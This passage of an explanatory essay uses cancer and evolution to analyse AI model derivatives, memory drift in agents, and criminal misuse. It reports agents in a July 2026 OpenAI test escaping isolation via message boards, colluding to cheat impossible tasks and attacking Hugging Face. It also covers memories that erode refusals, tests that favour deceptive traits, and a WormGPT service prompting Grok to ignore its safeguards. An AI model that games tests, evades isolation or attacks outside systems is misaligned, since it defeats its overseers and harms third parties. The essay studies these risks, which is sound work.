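In a second letter to PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) try to make the distinction measurable. They ask regulators to check whether a system can create new instances by itself, whether changes to its prompts, memory or code persist in later versions, whether it has ways of producing variants, whether anything selects among those variants, and whether it can reach outside systems such as browsers or cloud servers.

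Alder-Clinic has the second property because later copies inherit its weights. It has the third because anyone with the weights can fine-tune or merge them, and the fourth because surgeries choose between booking assistants. It lacks the first, and whether it has the fifth depends on how a surgery sets it up. Most published derivatives are probably similar. Boudry considers the first property decisive, so the checklist shows where the disagreement is but doesn't resolve it.

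Rana and Singh also want developers to keep records of each system's ancestry, and to release only agent variants that are digitally signed and that the developer can revoke. They propose outright bans too, including one on agents that acquire cloud servers by themselves. These rules are clear, but the letter gives no numerical limits for the other properties, such as persistence or variation. Revocation would work on a hosted service, but the owner of a private computer could remove the check.

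### When control selects for escape

Both sides of the PNAS exchange agree that if systems had already gone feral, an incomplete attempt to eliminate them would tend to leave the ones best able to evade it. Antibiotics similarly leave resistant bacteria behind, and Cadotte points out that cancer treatment has the same problem.

Suppose a tumour has a billion cells, a million of which resist a drug. The drug kills 99.9 percent of the others and none of the resistant ones. About two million cells remain. The tumour has shrunk to 0.2 percent of its former size, which looks like an excellent response, but resistant cells now make up half of it, up from 0.1 percent. One course of treatment has multiplied the ratio of resistant cells to other cells by 1,000. A steady 1.2-fold increase each month would take about 38 months to produce the same change. When the tumour regrows, the same drug will work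 much less well.

In adaptive therapy, doctors try to avoid this by giving enough of the drug to shrink the tumour, then stopping while many treatable cells are still alive. Without the drug, those cells compete with the resistant ones for space and nutrients. If resistance puts cells at a disadvantage, for example because they use energy to pump the drug out, the treatable cells may outgrow the resistant ones until the next round of treatment. The aim is to control the cancer for longer, not to cure it. In an early trial in advanced prostate cancer, doctors paused a drug once a blood marker had halved and restarted it when the marker returned to its original level. The disease took longer to progress than in a comparison group on continuous treatment, but the trial was small and not randomised.

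Takedowns of stripped models could also select for models that evade deletion. Suppose a platform deleted any model that answered 50 standard harmful questions. A derivative that refused those 50 questions but answered similar ones would survive, and models built from it would probably inherit that behaviour. This resembles drug resistance more closely than renaming a model to avoid deletion does. A name isn't part of the weights, so with renaming only the makers would adapt. The resistant derivative is still a prediction, and somebody would probably train such a model on purpose.

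The equivalent of adaptive therapy would be to leave some openly labelled models online so that fewer people look for hidden ones. This could work only if concealment puts a model at a disadvantage and the two kinds compete for the same users. The first condition seems plausible, because hidden models are harder to find. The second holds only partly. Treatable cells hold back resistant ones by taking up space that both need, but a labelled model can hold back a hidden one only by giving its users what they want. If a user wants help with a crime, that is the harm the platform hopes to prevent. Even a stable number of stripped models could therefore keep doing damage, whereas a patient can often live with a small, stable tumour.

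Boudry expects any contest with feral AI to resemble the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side has won permanently and nothing truly catastrophic has happened in decades. That record is somewhat reassuring, but people write most of the improvements on both sides, so it is weak evidence about programs that would improve through their own reproduction.

### Selecting for one trait and getting another

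Until recently, most of this debate relied on analogy. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a market determined which AI agents lasted. Each run had 20 agents and 25 rounds. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts. In every round they had to solve an arithmetic problem such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

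Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, it paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, it paid no fines but was charged 1 unit for every token it produced. The experimenters replaced each bankrupt agent by taking the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents and having the model rewrite it with some variation. Nobody told the agents the payment rules or how well they were doing, so they could not plan around the incentives.

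At the initial accuracy of 37 percent, an average agent in the first market lost 215 units a round and would go bankrupt in the fifth round. It needed to be right 80 percent of the time to break even. In the second market, an average agent initially used 309 tokens and lost 209 units a round.

| | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
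| Charge for each token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No payments, random removal | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The collapse in accuracy under the token charge is the most important result, because that market neither rewarded nor punished accuracy. Agents that wrote out their working used more tokens and got more answers right, so selection against long answers also removed correct ones. Surviving prompts contained instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". The version with random removal is evidence that rewriting the prompts did not by itself make agents worse. Prompts were rewritten there too, and accuracy rose, although with only ten runs that rise could be chance.

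Pilgrim and colleagues describe their design as close to an ordinary evolutionary algorithm with money as the score. People wrote the rules and ran the copying program, so Boudry could fairly classify it as breeding, but nobody involved wanted wrong answers. The experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that human-run selection can spread a harmful trait that no one chose, and it provides little evidence about feral AI. The effect also depended on a market in which nobody checked the answers. A customer who noticed that nine out of ten were wrong would presumably stop paying. Derivatives of open models are most exposed to this effect where mistakes are hard to see, for example if people choose a compressed model for its speed and don't notice that it has become less reliable at refusing harmful requests.

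Tests of safety can have the same weakness. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated models that reproduce according to their scores on an alignment test. Each model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers: how good it looks on the test and how much good it does in the world. A deceptive belief looks good but does harm. If the correlation between the two numbers is ρ and both are centred on zero, the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

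1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

With no correlation, a quarter of beliefs start out deceptive, compared with about a tenth at a correlation of 0.8. In the simplest simulation, repeated 50 times for each setting, selection by an uncorrelated test raised the deceptive share from a quarter to about 35 percent, while a perfect test eliminated deceptive beliefs. When the test was held fixed, stricter selection made the population settle sooner, but the final deceptive share stayed between 19 and 21 percent.

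In a later version of the simulation, Eicher drew beliefs from good, neutral and deceptive clusters. When the deceptive cluster supplied only 10 percent of the beliefs, deceptive ones still made up 32 percent at the end. That comparison probably overstates the rise, because the final count also classed as deceptive some beliefs from the neutral cluster that look slightly good and do slight harm. Good and deceptive beliefs also had the same average test score, so the test was bound to have trouble telling them apart. The simulation shows the effects of a poor test, but not how poor real tests are. It is still relevant to Boudry's argument that companies select against deception by retraining models that deceive. Retraining works to the extent that the companies' tests detect deception, and stricter selection doesn't make up for a test that misses it.

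Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, considers a more distant case, in which AI systems design their own successors. People control each program's fitness by deciding how much computing power it gets, but they don't control what it designs. DNA mutations are small and roughly reversible, but a redesigned program may have little in common with its parent. Harris therefore represents evolution as a tree that keeps branching into new programs and never returns to an old one.

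Fitness need not rise in this model, because each program might design a worse one. Long-run success depends on a lineage's average growth over many generations. Suppose one program doubles its numbers in a single generation but its descendants only hold steady, while a rival line grows by a factor of 1.2 every generation. The rival line overtakes the first in the fourth generation, since 1.2⁴ is about 2.07.

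Harris proves that average fitness climbs to the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which makes only exact copies of itself from then on. Open-weight models come close to the second condition, because a released file stays available in its original form however many people modify it, whereas a cell line has no such archive. But high fitness need not mean safety. If people award computing power partly on impressions that a program can manipulate, selection favours deception as well as real ability. Harris suggests awarding it for objectively measured performance instead. The market experiment shows that this can fail too, since token use is an objective measure.

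Harris's theory assumes that machines produce the variants and people select them. People usually do both for today's derivative AI models, so they have more chances to intervene than the theory allows for.

### Traits that are common because of one ancestor

A trait can become common without being favoured. When a few individuals found a new population, their descendants inherit whatever traits the founders happened to have, which biologists call a founder effect. Similarly, if a cell collects a hundred harmless mutations before it acquires the driver mutation that makes it multiply into a tumour, every cell in the resulting clone starts with all hundred. Finding a mutation throughout a tumour therefore does not prove that it helped the tumour grow.

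In the simulated market, chance alone was enough to eliminate most lineages. When agents were removed at random, so that none had an advantage, an average of only 6.7 of the 20 original agents still had descendants after 25 rounds. The largest lineage made up 32 percent of the population, when an equal share would have been 5 percent. Selection under the token charge made the pattern stronger, and in eight of ten runs the whole final population descended from a single original agent. Any quirk in that agent's prompt, useful or not, could have spread with it.

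In *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, Cebrian (2026) looked for founder effects in a July 2025 snapshot of 1.86 million Hugging Face entries, tracking the ability to handle images as well as text. This ability spread largely through the descendants of a few early models. Fine-tuning a text-only model added it in only 50 of 22,928 recorded cases (0.2 percent). Of the fine-tuned models that had the ability, 94.5 percent came from parents that already did. The most popular parent accounted for 28 percent of the recorded fine-tunes from one image-capable model to another, and the top three for 49 percent. About 60 percent of image-capable models had no recorded parent, either because somebody built them separately or because nobody entered the information.

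A large number of descendants is therefore weak evidence of selection, though selection is still possible, since people may have chosen those parents because they handled images well. Suppose Alder has a harmless habit of ending its answers with a question, and a rival model called Birch doesn't. If Alder came out first and has 900 derivatives while Birch has 100, then 90 percent of derivatives may share the habit even if every user is indifferent to it. Because Alder's 900 derivatives share a parent, they are closer to one observation than to 900.

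Safety stripping should be less prone to this problem than image handling, because many people have removed refusals independently. A founder effect could still explain why so many applications use a particular stripped family that a catalogue includes by default. To find out whether people choose stripped models because they don't refuse, researchers would have to compare stripped and unstripped derivatives matched by parent, publication date and distribution channel, and repeat the comparison across many parents.

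## Drift in long-running agents that keep a memory

The derivatives described so far differ from their parents because somebody changed the weights. An agent that runs for months can change its behaviour even if its weights stay the same, because it acts on notes it has built up. The nearest counterpart in the body is ageing tissue, where cells collect mutations for decades, usually without starting a tumour.

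### How mutations build up with age

*Somatic mutation rates scale with lifespan across mammals* (Cagan, Baez-Ortega and colleagues, 2022) measured this build-up in the lining of the gut. The lining is full of tiny pits called crypts. All the cells in a crypt descend from a single recent stem cell, so sequencing the crypt reveals the mutations that stem cell had accumulated. The team sequenced 208 crypts from 56 individuals of 16 mammal species, including humans, mice and giraffes.

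In the five species with enough individuals to compare, the number of mutations rose linearly with age. Humans gained about 47 single-letter changes per genome each year, and mice 796. Across species, the yearly rate was roughly inversely proportional to lifespan, defined as the age by which 80 percent of animals that reached adulthood had died. A giraffe gains about 99 changes a year over 24 years and a naked mole-rat about 93 over 25 years, so both end up with between 2,300 and 2,400, although the giraffe is some 23,000 times heavier. Lifespans differed 30-fold across the species, but the totals at the end of life differed only about threefold.

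Cagan and colleagues suggest that evolution has held mutation rates down in animals that live longer. Part of the pattern may simply reflect how often stem cells divide. According to *Adult stem cell activity in naked mole rats for long-term tissue maintenance*, stem cells in the colon divide about 181 times a year in mice and 50 times in humans. Counting mutations per division instead of per year shrinks the gap between the two species from 17-fold to about 5-fold. The similarity in lifetime mutation totals across species may also not hold in every tissue. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* cites a study of blood stem cells in which humans ended life with many more mutations than mice.

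The gut mutations showed no sign of selection, which is the more useful result for a comparison with agents. In the 12 species the team could check, mutations that alter proteins were about as common as expected by chance. Few mutations fell within genes, so the team could have missed weak selection. Still, most of the mutations seem to build up without helping or hurting the cell that carries them. Each new mutation has some chance of being a driver, but the build-up alone doesn't make a cell multiply.

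### What changes when the weights stay fixed

Suppose one surgery's Alder-Clinic agent has run for a year. Its weights have not changed, but the material the software gives the model has grown. The agent keeps notes on individual conversations. To save space, the software condenses old notes into summaries, and later condenses those summaries again. The agent also saves routines, such as a script for moving an appointment, and can edit its own standing instructions.

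The surgery charges patients for missed appointments unless they had a good reason. One patient misses an appointment because her bus broke down, so the agent waives the fee, and she gives the agent five stars. The agent then writes "Waived missed-appointment fee. Patient very happy" in its notes, which is true but omits the reason for the waiver.

A month later, a patient who simply forgot his appointment complains about the fee. The software retrieves the earlier note because it resembles his message, and adds it to the context. The model treats the note as a precedent and waives the fee again. This patient also gives five stars, and the agent writes a second note that seems to confirm the first. The error began when the agent left the reason for the first waiver out of its note. It persisted because the ratings measured whether patients were pleased, not whether the surgery could afford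 to lose the fee.

A summary can then make the error permanent. If the software condenses twenty such notes into "patients appreciate it when we waive fees" and deletes the originals, nobody can recover the reason from the agent's memory. Even a fairly careful summariser loses detail over repeated rounds. If a qualification has a 90 percent chance of surviving each round, it has about a 35 percent chance of surviving ten. Once the notes are gone, the software has nothing to check the summary against, whereas a cell can often repair damage to one strand of its DNA by copying from the other.

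Saved routines can also carry errors. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave agents a harmless task that might lead them to write a software tool, then a similar task with a hidden security risk. Across 25 pairs of tasks and eight models, an average of 65.5 percent of the second tasks ended unsafely. In some cases the stored tool was flawed, and in others the agent used a sound tool carelessly. One agent built a tool to strip personal details from customer records, then reused it on medical records without removing ages and postcodes, which can identify a patient. An agent without a stored tool might have made some of the same mistakes, so the stored tools may not account for the whole figure.

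Edits to an agent's procedures can do damage even when each edit looks sensible. In another of the team's experiments, a program spent 20 rounds rearranging the steps of a coding system to improve its results. The best version generated three answers and combined them into one. Its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent, apparently because the combining step favoured detailed answers, which are often more harmful when the request is harmful.

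### Random and directed drift

Drift is a gradual departure from the behaviour an agent started with. It can be random, with each session pushing the agent a little in no consistent direction. Suppose the shifts average zero, have a typical size σ and are independent of one another. After t sessions, the shifts have partly cancelled out, and

expected squared distance from the start = σ² × t

The agent's typical distance from its starting point therefore grows only with the square root of the number of sessions. After 100 sessions, that distance is about 10 times as large as the shift from a single session.

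Drift becomes directed when the shifts lean one way, for example because the agent reuses the notes that earned good ratings. If the average shift is m, then

expected squared distance from the start = m² × t² + σ² × t

Over a long enough time, the first term dominates, and the distance itself grows in proportion to time. The table uses σ = 1 and m = 0.1, so the lean is only a tenth of the typical random shift.

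| Sessions | Typical distance, random drift | Typical distance with a slight lean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 105 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,005 |

A test of ten sessions would miss the lean almost entirely, but after 10,000 sessions the lean has moved the agent ten times as far. Short experiments are therefore poor at detecting the drift that matters most in long deployments.

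Random drift predicts the straight lines that Cagan's team found. Nearly every new mutation changes a different position in the genome, so the number of changed positions corresponds to the squared distance, which grows linearly under random drift, rather than to the distance itself.

An investigator could tell the two kinds of drift apart by starting many copies of an agent with the same empty memory. Random drift would change the copies' behaviour in different directions, while directed drift would change it in the same direction. This test can mislead when the starting behaviour is close to a limit. An agent that already refuses 99 percent of harmful requests has almost no room to refuse more, so even random changes would lower the average refusal rate and look like directed drift. Comparing agents that receive feedback with agents that don't is more informative.

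### Experiments on memory and unsafe behaviour

Shao and colleagues tested whether ordinary experience could weaken an agent's refusals. They built a coding agent on Qwen3-Coder-480B and had it work through a standard set of programming problems for three rounds, writing down strategies as it went. The agent refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code before this, and 54.4 percent with the strategies in its prompt. The share of requests that resulted in a successful attack, by the test's standard, rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. The weights didn't change, unlike in emergent misalignment, which comes from fine-tuning. But they only compared prompts with and without the strategies, so any long block of coding advice might have had some of the same effect.

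They also wrote 40 short histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which a questionable shortcut had earned good feedback. They then tested seven leading models on new cases where the shortcut would do harm. None of the models behaved unsafely without the history, but with it they did so in 71.8 percent of cases on average. In one case, a medical agent whose past patients had liked being reassured told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The experiment shows that a bad memory can make an agent unsafe, but it doesn't measure how often an agent would acquire one, because the researchers wrote the histories by hand.

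In a third experiment, the memory formed on its own as a customer service agent dealt with simulated users for 100 rounds, with a ten-question test every ten rounds. The agent's behaviour stayed stable for most of the first 60 rounds and then collapsed. The logs record that between rounds 50 and 60 it granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. Each answer moves a test result by 10 points, and the experiment covered a single scenario with one model. Still, the specific cause found in the logs makes the change more convincing than a jump in a noisy curve would be.

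Neither drift formula allows for a sudden collapse of this kind, since both add up many small steps. The collapse is more like what happens when a cell carries harmless mutations for years and then acquires a driver mutation. An agent's long stable record would be weak evidence about its next ten rounds. When the same team let models retrain their own weights, safety declined gradually over 200 training steps.

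### How much feedback adds

In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of feedback from that of starting with bad memories. They tested nine models on 108 question-and-answer cases, in fields such as health and finance, and on 83 cases in which the agent used tools such as email. Each memory started with both sound and misleading entries. Every case had three rounds of related questions, and the agent's answer to each round went into its memory. In half of the tests, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious answers.

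The table shows the average share of unsafe responses, calculated from the results for individual models because three of the paper's six overall averages don't match those results. For example, Xie and colleagues report 71.6 percent for the first round with feedback, but their results for individual models average 75.4 percent across the two kinds of case.

| Kind of case | Biased feedback | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
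|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | No | 76.2% | 77.5% | 75.2% |
| Question and answer | Yes | 76.2% | 84.2% | 85.5% |
| Tool use | No | 75.6% | 81.6% | 84.3% |
| Tool use | Yes | 74.5% | 85.6% | 90.1% |

In the question-and-answer cases, agents without feedback got no worse, while those with feedback were about 10 points less safe by the third round. This is good evidence of directed drift, although the researchers designed the feedback to push the agents in a harmful direction.

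The tool-use cases are harder to interpret because agents became less safe even without feedback. The later questions were probably riskier, and memory was probably not the reason, since two of the models still went from 78 to 89 percent unsafe responses when they answered the same questions without memory. Feedback added only about 6 points in these cases.

In the first round of question-and-answer cases, three models gave unsafe answers 40 percent of the time without memory and 79 percent with memory that contained the planted entries. In the tool-use cases, the two models tested did equally badly with and without memory. With a more structured memory system, those two models were safer than with no memory, giving unsafe responses about 60 percent of the time in the first round. Xie and colleagues conclude that the failures come from memory and not from something the models lack, but their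 results support this only for the question-and-answer cases.

GPT-5.2 graded the responses. Its reported accuracy of 96.2 percent on 50 hand-labelled responses can't be exact, since each response counts for 2 percentage points, but an error that small would not change the main pattern.

An agent can also drift when every reward it receives is deserved. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave agents mathematics problems that they could solve by reasoning alone or with a coding tool. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. They deducted 0.2 units for reasoning alone and 0.7 for using the tool. The tool is therefore worth using on a hard problem if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points, and on an easy problem if it raises it by more than about 42.

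The agents first worked through up to five easy problems, where skipping the tool was usually rewarded. After each problem, the software added the agent's choice and its reward to a history, which the agent saw before its next decision. The team then tested the agents on hard problems. All four versions used the tool less as their history of easy problems grew. Tool use fell from 57.3 to 17.2 percent for a small Qwen model trained to use the tool, and from 58.6 to 47.1 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. Accuracy on the hard problems fell by 4.5 to 14 percentage points.

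Han and colleagues describe this as a tipping process, in which an agent's policy flips from one state to another, but their mathematics results look more like a steady decline. The untrained Qwen model used the tool in 38.2, 32.5, 27.4 and 24.8 percent of hard problems after two, three, four and five easy ones. Skipping a useful tool is also a milder failure than helping someone write malware. However, the experiment does show that an agent can learn a bad habit without anyone rewarding bad behaviour, simply by meeting a run of cases where the habit works.

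### Partial remedies and missing long-term evidence

Simple warnings help somewhat. When Shao's team told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision, it refused 66.9 percent of harmful requests, up from 54.4 percent but still far below the original 99.4 percent. Xie's team gave agents tools for looking up facts and correcting their own memories, which cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's unsafe answers in the first question-and-answer round from 67 to 19 percent. Biased feedback then reduced some of the protection. With the same tools, GPT-5's unsafe answers rose from 16 percent in the first round to 46 percent in the third. An operator can also wipe the memory or let old entries expire.

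*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports results from 847 simulated workflows, in which Rath modelled the typical behaviour of GPT-4 and Claude 3 systems. In the simulation, drifting systems completed 50.6 percent of their tasks, compared with 87.3 percent for stable ones, and drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. The abstract states that the workflows were simulated, but the limitations section refers to "observation windows" of up to 18 months and to data from financial services, which makes the results sound like observations of deployed agents. The simulation can illustrate how drift might unfold if its assumptions are right, but it does not show how common drift is.

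The other three papers tested real models, but only on short or artificial histories. The longest run lasted 100 rounds, and all the models came out in 2025 or earlier. None of the three measured how far a current agent drifts over several months of ordinary work.

### When a drifting agent would meet the four-part test

The single agent at one surgery meets the first condition, because its model descends from Alder. It fails the second as long as its notes stay where they are, since a new copy started from the weights alone would not waive fees so freely. It also fails the third, because although good ratings may keep a note in use longer, they don't produce more copies of the agent or keep it running longer. The fourth condition could hold if the lost fees hurt the surgery. Such an agent resembles an old cell in a tissue that isn't growing, which has many mutations but isn't multiplying.

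The firm that runs the booking service could supply the missing multiplication by copying memories. Suppose it gives agents at new surgeries the notes of highly rated agents. If each agent with the fee-waiving habit passes it to one more agent a month, the habit spreads from one agent to more than 100 in seven months. New copies would inherit the change, the ratings it earns would cause more copying, and the lost income would damage the service that all the agents depend on, so the drifting lineage would meet all four conditions.

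If the firm always copied the notes of its oldest agent, whatever its ratings, the habit could spread just as widely through a founder effect, without meeting the third condition. To tell the two cases apart, the firm could compare how often it copies similar sets of notes with and without the habit. None of the memory experiments copied notes between agents based on the agents' results. The closest example is a simulated market in which Pilgrim and colleagues rewrote the prompts of profitable agents, and a harmful trait did spread there.

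A shared memory has a different effect. If a hundred agents read from one database, a bad note can reach all of them at their next session without anyone copying an agent, which is faster than any clone of cells can spread. The change is also easier to reverse, at least early on, because deleting the note removes it for every agent. The number of agents stays the same, and no unchanged agents remain for the changed ones to outgrow. This is more like a faulty signal reaching every cell in a tissue than the growth of a clone, so a shared note would usually fail the third condition.

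Han's team showed how a shared history can change a group. Eight agents, all running a small Qwen model, chose whether to collude in each of three rounds. Each could see everyone's earlier choices and results. If enough agents colluded, each colluder's capital grew by 20 percent. If too few did, each colluder lost 20 percent, while the others kept what they had. Colluding therefore increased an agent's capital on average only if the chance of success was above one half.

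When four colluders were enough to succeed, training against collusion cut the initial collusion rate from 76.8 to 35.7 percent. At that rate, a colluding agent would find at least three partners about 48 percent of the time, assuming the agents chose independently. That is close to the break-even point, so luck in the first round could decide what happened next. In one run, five agents colluded, then seven, then all eight. When success needed six or eight colluders, early failures drove collusion down, often to almost nothing. Behaviour in this game tipped, as the paper's title suggests, but it could also tip back towards what the agents had learned in training.

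Such changes are not inevitable. In a separate bargaining game, the team gave each agent the role of pushing a number up or down. A model trained to keep to its role rarely strayed from it in any of the six rounds, while models without this training did so more often as the game went on.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In one real incident, behaviour spread quickly among agents that were not copying themselves. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, carried out with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

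In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skills. They were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to exchange messages. One agent set up a message board on 8 July, and more than 50 had joined within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they worked together on ways to cheat. On 11 July, some began to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, and about 700 joined in.

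In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a shorter summary, Greenblatt (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model was responsible for most of the activity and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5 percent. Many participants therefore had the same weights, but no agent was the offspring of another. OpenAI's test launched the agents, and further batches on 10 and 11 July increased the number on the board.

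Messages explain the spread among these agents better than inherited change does. Shared weights can't explain why one agent joined the attack and another running the same model did not. Within a few days, agents found the board, read what others had discovered and took on tasks. The agent that started the board passed a file of its research to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then coordinated hundreds of others. Of 30 agents METR sampled, 9 had received assignments that traced back to this coordinator. The file was a form of copied memory, and the board acted as shared memory because agents launched later could read what earlier agents had left there.

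The weights may still have given all the agents running one model the same tendency to look for ways around a test, just as every cell in inherited retinoblastoma starts with one of the two changes it needs to become cancerous. The impossible tasks and the messages could then have determined which agents acted on that tendency. The small share of activity from GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't settle whether this happened unless we also know how many agents ran each model.

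The attack fits the four-part test poorly. The agents shared a parent model, and newcomers could pick up the behaviour from the board. The agents also misused OpenAI's systems, on which they depended, and attacked an outside company. But nothing in either account suggests that joining the attack led to an agent being copied more or running longer. Some agents even ended their own runs to give the others information about the scoring. Both accounts are limited because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They said these tools were often unreliable.

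The investigation also left out events directly relevant to inheritance. Greenblatt notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. If that training rewarded agents for what they gained from the boards, it could have built the habit into the weights, and every later model trained from those weights would start with it. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to check whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Researchers could look for an inherited tendency by giving impossible tasks to new agents that have no messages from earlier ones, and comparing model versions from before and after the May training.

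## Variants that use the parent model's name, trust and infrastructure

OpenAI launched the agents that attacked Hugging Face and supplied the computers they ran on. In other cases, people use a developer's computers without permission, or use its name to win trust for something it didn't make. A tumour also lives on the resources of the body it came from. Most safety-stripped models lack a larger system that they draw on and harm, but the variants in these cases might have one.

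### How a tumour gets blood and avoids immune attack

When tumour cells run short of oxygen, they release a protein called VEGF, which healthy tissue also releases while a wound heals. VEGF makes the cells that line nearby blood vessels divide and grow towards the tumour, where they form new capillaries. These vessels consist mainly of the body's normal cells, which respond to VEGF as they would in a healing wound. Drugs that block VEGF slow some cancers. In a 2004 trial in advanced bowel cancer, adding one to chemotherapy raised median survival from 15.6 to 20.3 months. Tumours often adapt to these drugs, for example by using other growth signals or by growing along existing vessels.

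Tumours can also pass as healthy tissue. Some healthy cells display PD-L1, a protein that switches off T cells and so limits the damage from an immune response. Many tumours display a lot of it. Another surface protein, CD47, stops macrophages (immune cells that swallow debris and damaged cells) from swallowing healthy cells, and many cancers make extra amounts of it. Tumours can make the genuine proteins because they descend from the body's own cells and have the genes for both. Drugs that block PD-L1 or its receptor have given some patients long remissions, but a leading drug against CD47 failed in large trials.

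### What a variant can take from its parent

Suppose a model called Alder is popular. Someone who wants to profit from its popularity can put "Alder" on a file to attract people who trust the name. Programs written for Alder will also run a modified version with the same internal layout. If Alder's developer hosts the model online, an outsider can pay to run it on the developer's servers, or steal a customer's account and pay nothing.

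Of these resources, only the compatible software gives an advantage specifically to descendants of Alder. The name helps any file that carries it, including a virus, and the hosted service runs Alder itself.

### Criminal chatbots that run on mainstream models

In June 2023, a chatbot called WormGPT went on sale on a hacking forum, usually for €60 to €100 a month. It ran on GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and had no safeguards against writing scam emails or malicious code. Its makers closed it that August, on the day a journalist identified one of them, but other sellers kept using the name. In *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, Simonovich (2025) of the security company Cato Networks traced two of these later services to mainstream models.

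One of them, advertised in February 2025, ran on xAI's model Grok. The operator left Grok's weights unchanged and passed customers' questions to xAI's hosted service with a system prompt instructing Grok to ignore its safeguards. The other, advertised in October 2024, had a Telegram channel with about 7,500 members and ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral AI. Simonovich thinks its operator probably also fine-tuned Mixtral on criminal material.

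If he is right, the Mixtral service used an altered descendant of the parent model. The Grok service used the parent model itself with new instructions, and would work only as long as xAI's service kept accepting them.

Simonovich identified both models by jailbreaking the chatbots and asking how they worked. This evidence is imperfect because chatbots sometimes misidentify themselves. The Mixtral service also gave technical details that fit Mixtral, but those were already public. The best evidence is its leaked system prompt, which included an instruction not to answer as the standard Mixtral model. An operator running a different model would have had little reason to write that. The fine-tuning is less certain, since a prompt alone might explain the behaviour. One way to test this would be to give ordinary Mixtral the leaked prompt and compare its answers with the service's.

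The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a similar case, a hacking toolkit called Xanthorox. The toolkit relied on several commercial models, including Google's Gemini, though its sellers advertised it as a custom AI running on their own machines. Google disabled the accounts involved. The group concludes that criminals struggle to build their own models.

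These sellers used the parent model's abilities and, for Grok and Gemini, the developer's computers, but they hid the parent's name and traded on WormGPT's reputation or their own. Any harm to the parent's reputation would therefore start when an investigator revealed the connection.

Services that run on downloaded weights don't need the developer's servers. Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications running on uncensored models, and criminal forums where experienced users taught newcomers to build cheap replacements for WormGPT.

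### Stolen and resold access

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, the network's members collected customers' login credentials from public sources and used them to log in to accounts on AI services, including Microsoft's own. They bypassed safeguards and resold access with instructions for making forbidden content, including sexual images of celebrities. Some members wrote the tools, others adapted and sold them, and a third group made the images.

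Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia court in December 2024 and obtained an order to seize a website the network relied on. In February 2025 it named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. This account comes from Microsoft, the plaintiff, which doesn't say how many accounts the network entered or how much the victims paid. It also mentions no change to the models' weights, which a customer's login would not normally expose.

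The trade has continued. Sophos, a security company, found sellers on underground forums offering keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. A key is a code that lets a program use a paid account. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes groups that register accounts automatically and pool them, so that closing one account does little to disrupt them. It also reports that criminals tampered with LiteLLM, a widely used program for connecting to several AI services, and that this could have exposed many users' keys. In September, Anthropic (2026) reported that a politically motivated hacker had used stolen keys in a campaign against several victims.

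Stolen access to a model is the closest counterpart to a tumour's blood supply, because the thief uses computing that somebody else pays for. It also resembles the way a tumour disguises itself from the immune system, because a stolen key still passes the service's validity check. But a thief who runs the model unchanged has not created a new variant and spreads only access to the parent model.

### Borrowed names

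On 7 May 2026, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter was among the most popular on Hugging Face. Its makers imitated the name of OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its description almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository included a program that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the makers inflated these numbers to make the repository look legitimate, so the number of victims is unknown.

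Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes namesquatting as registering a name similar or identical to a known one to exploit its goodwill. Attackers use this tactic with other software as well as models. In early 2026, they published malicious packages disguised as add-ons for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can run programs on its user's computer.

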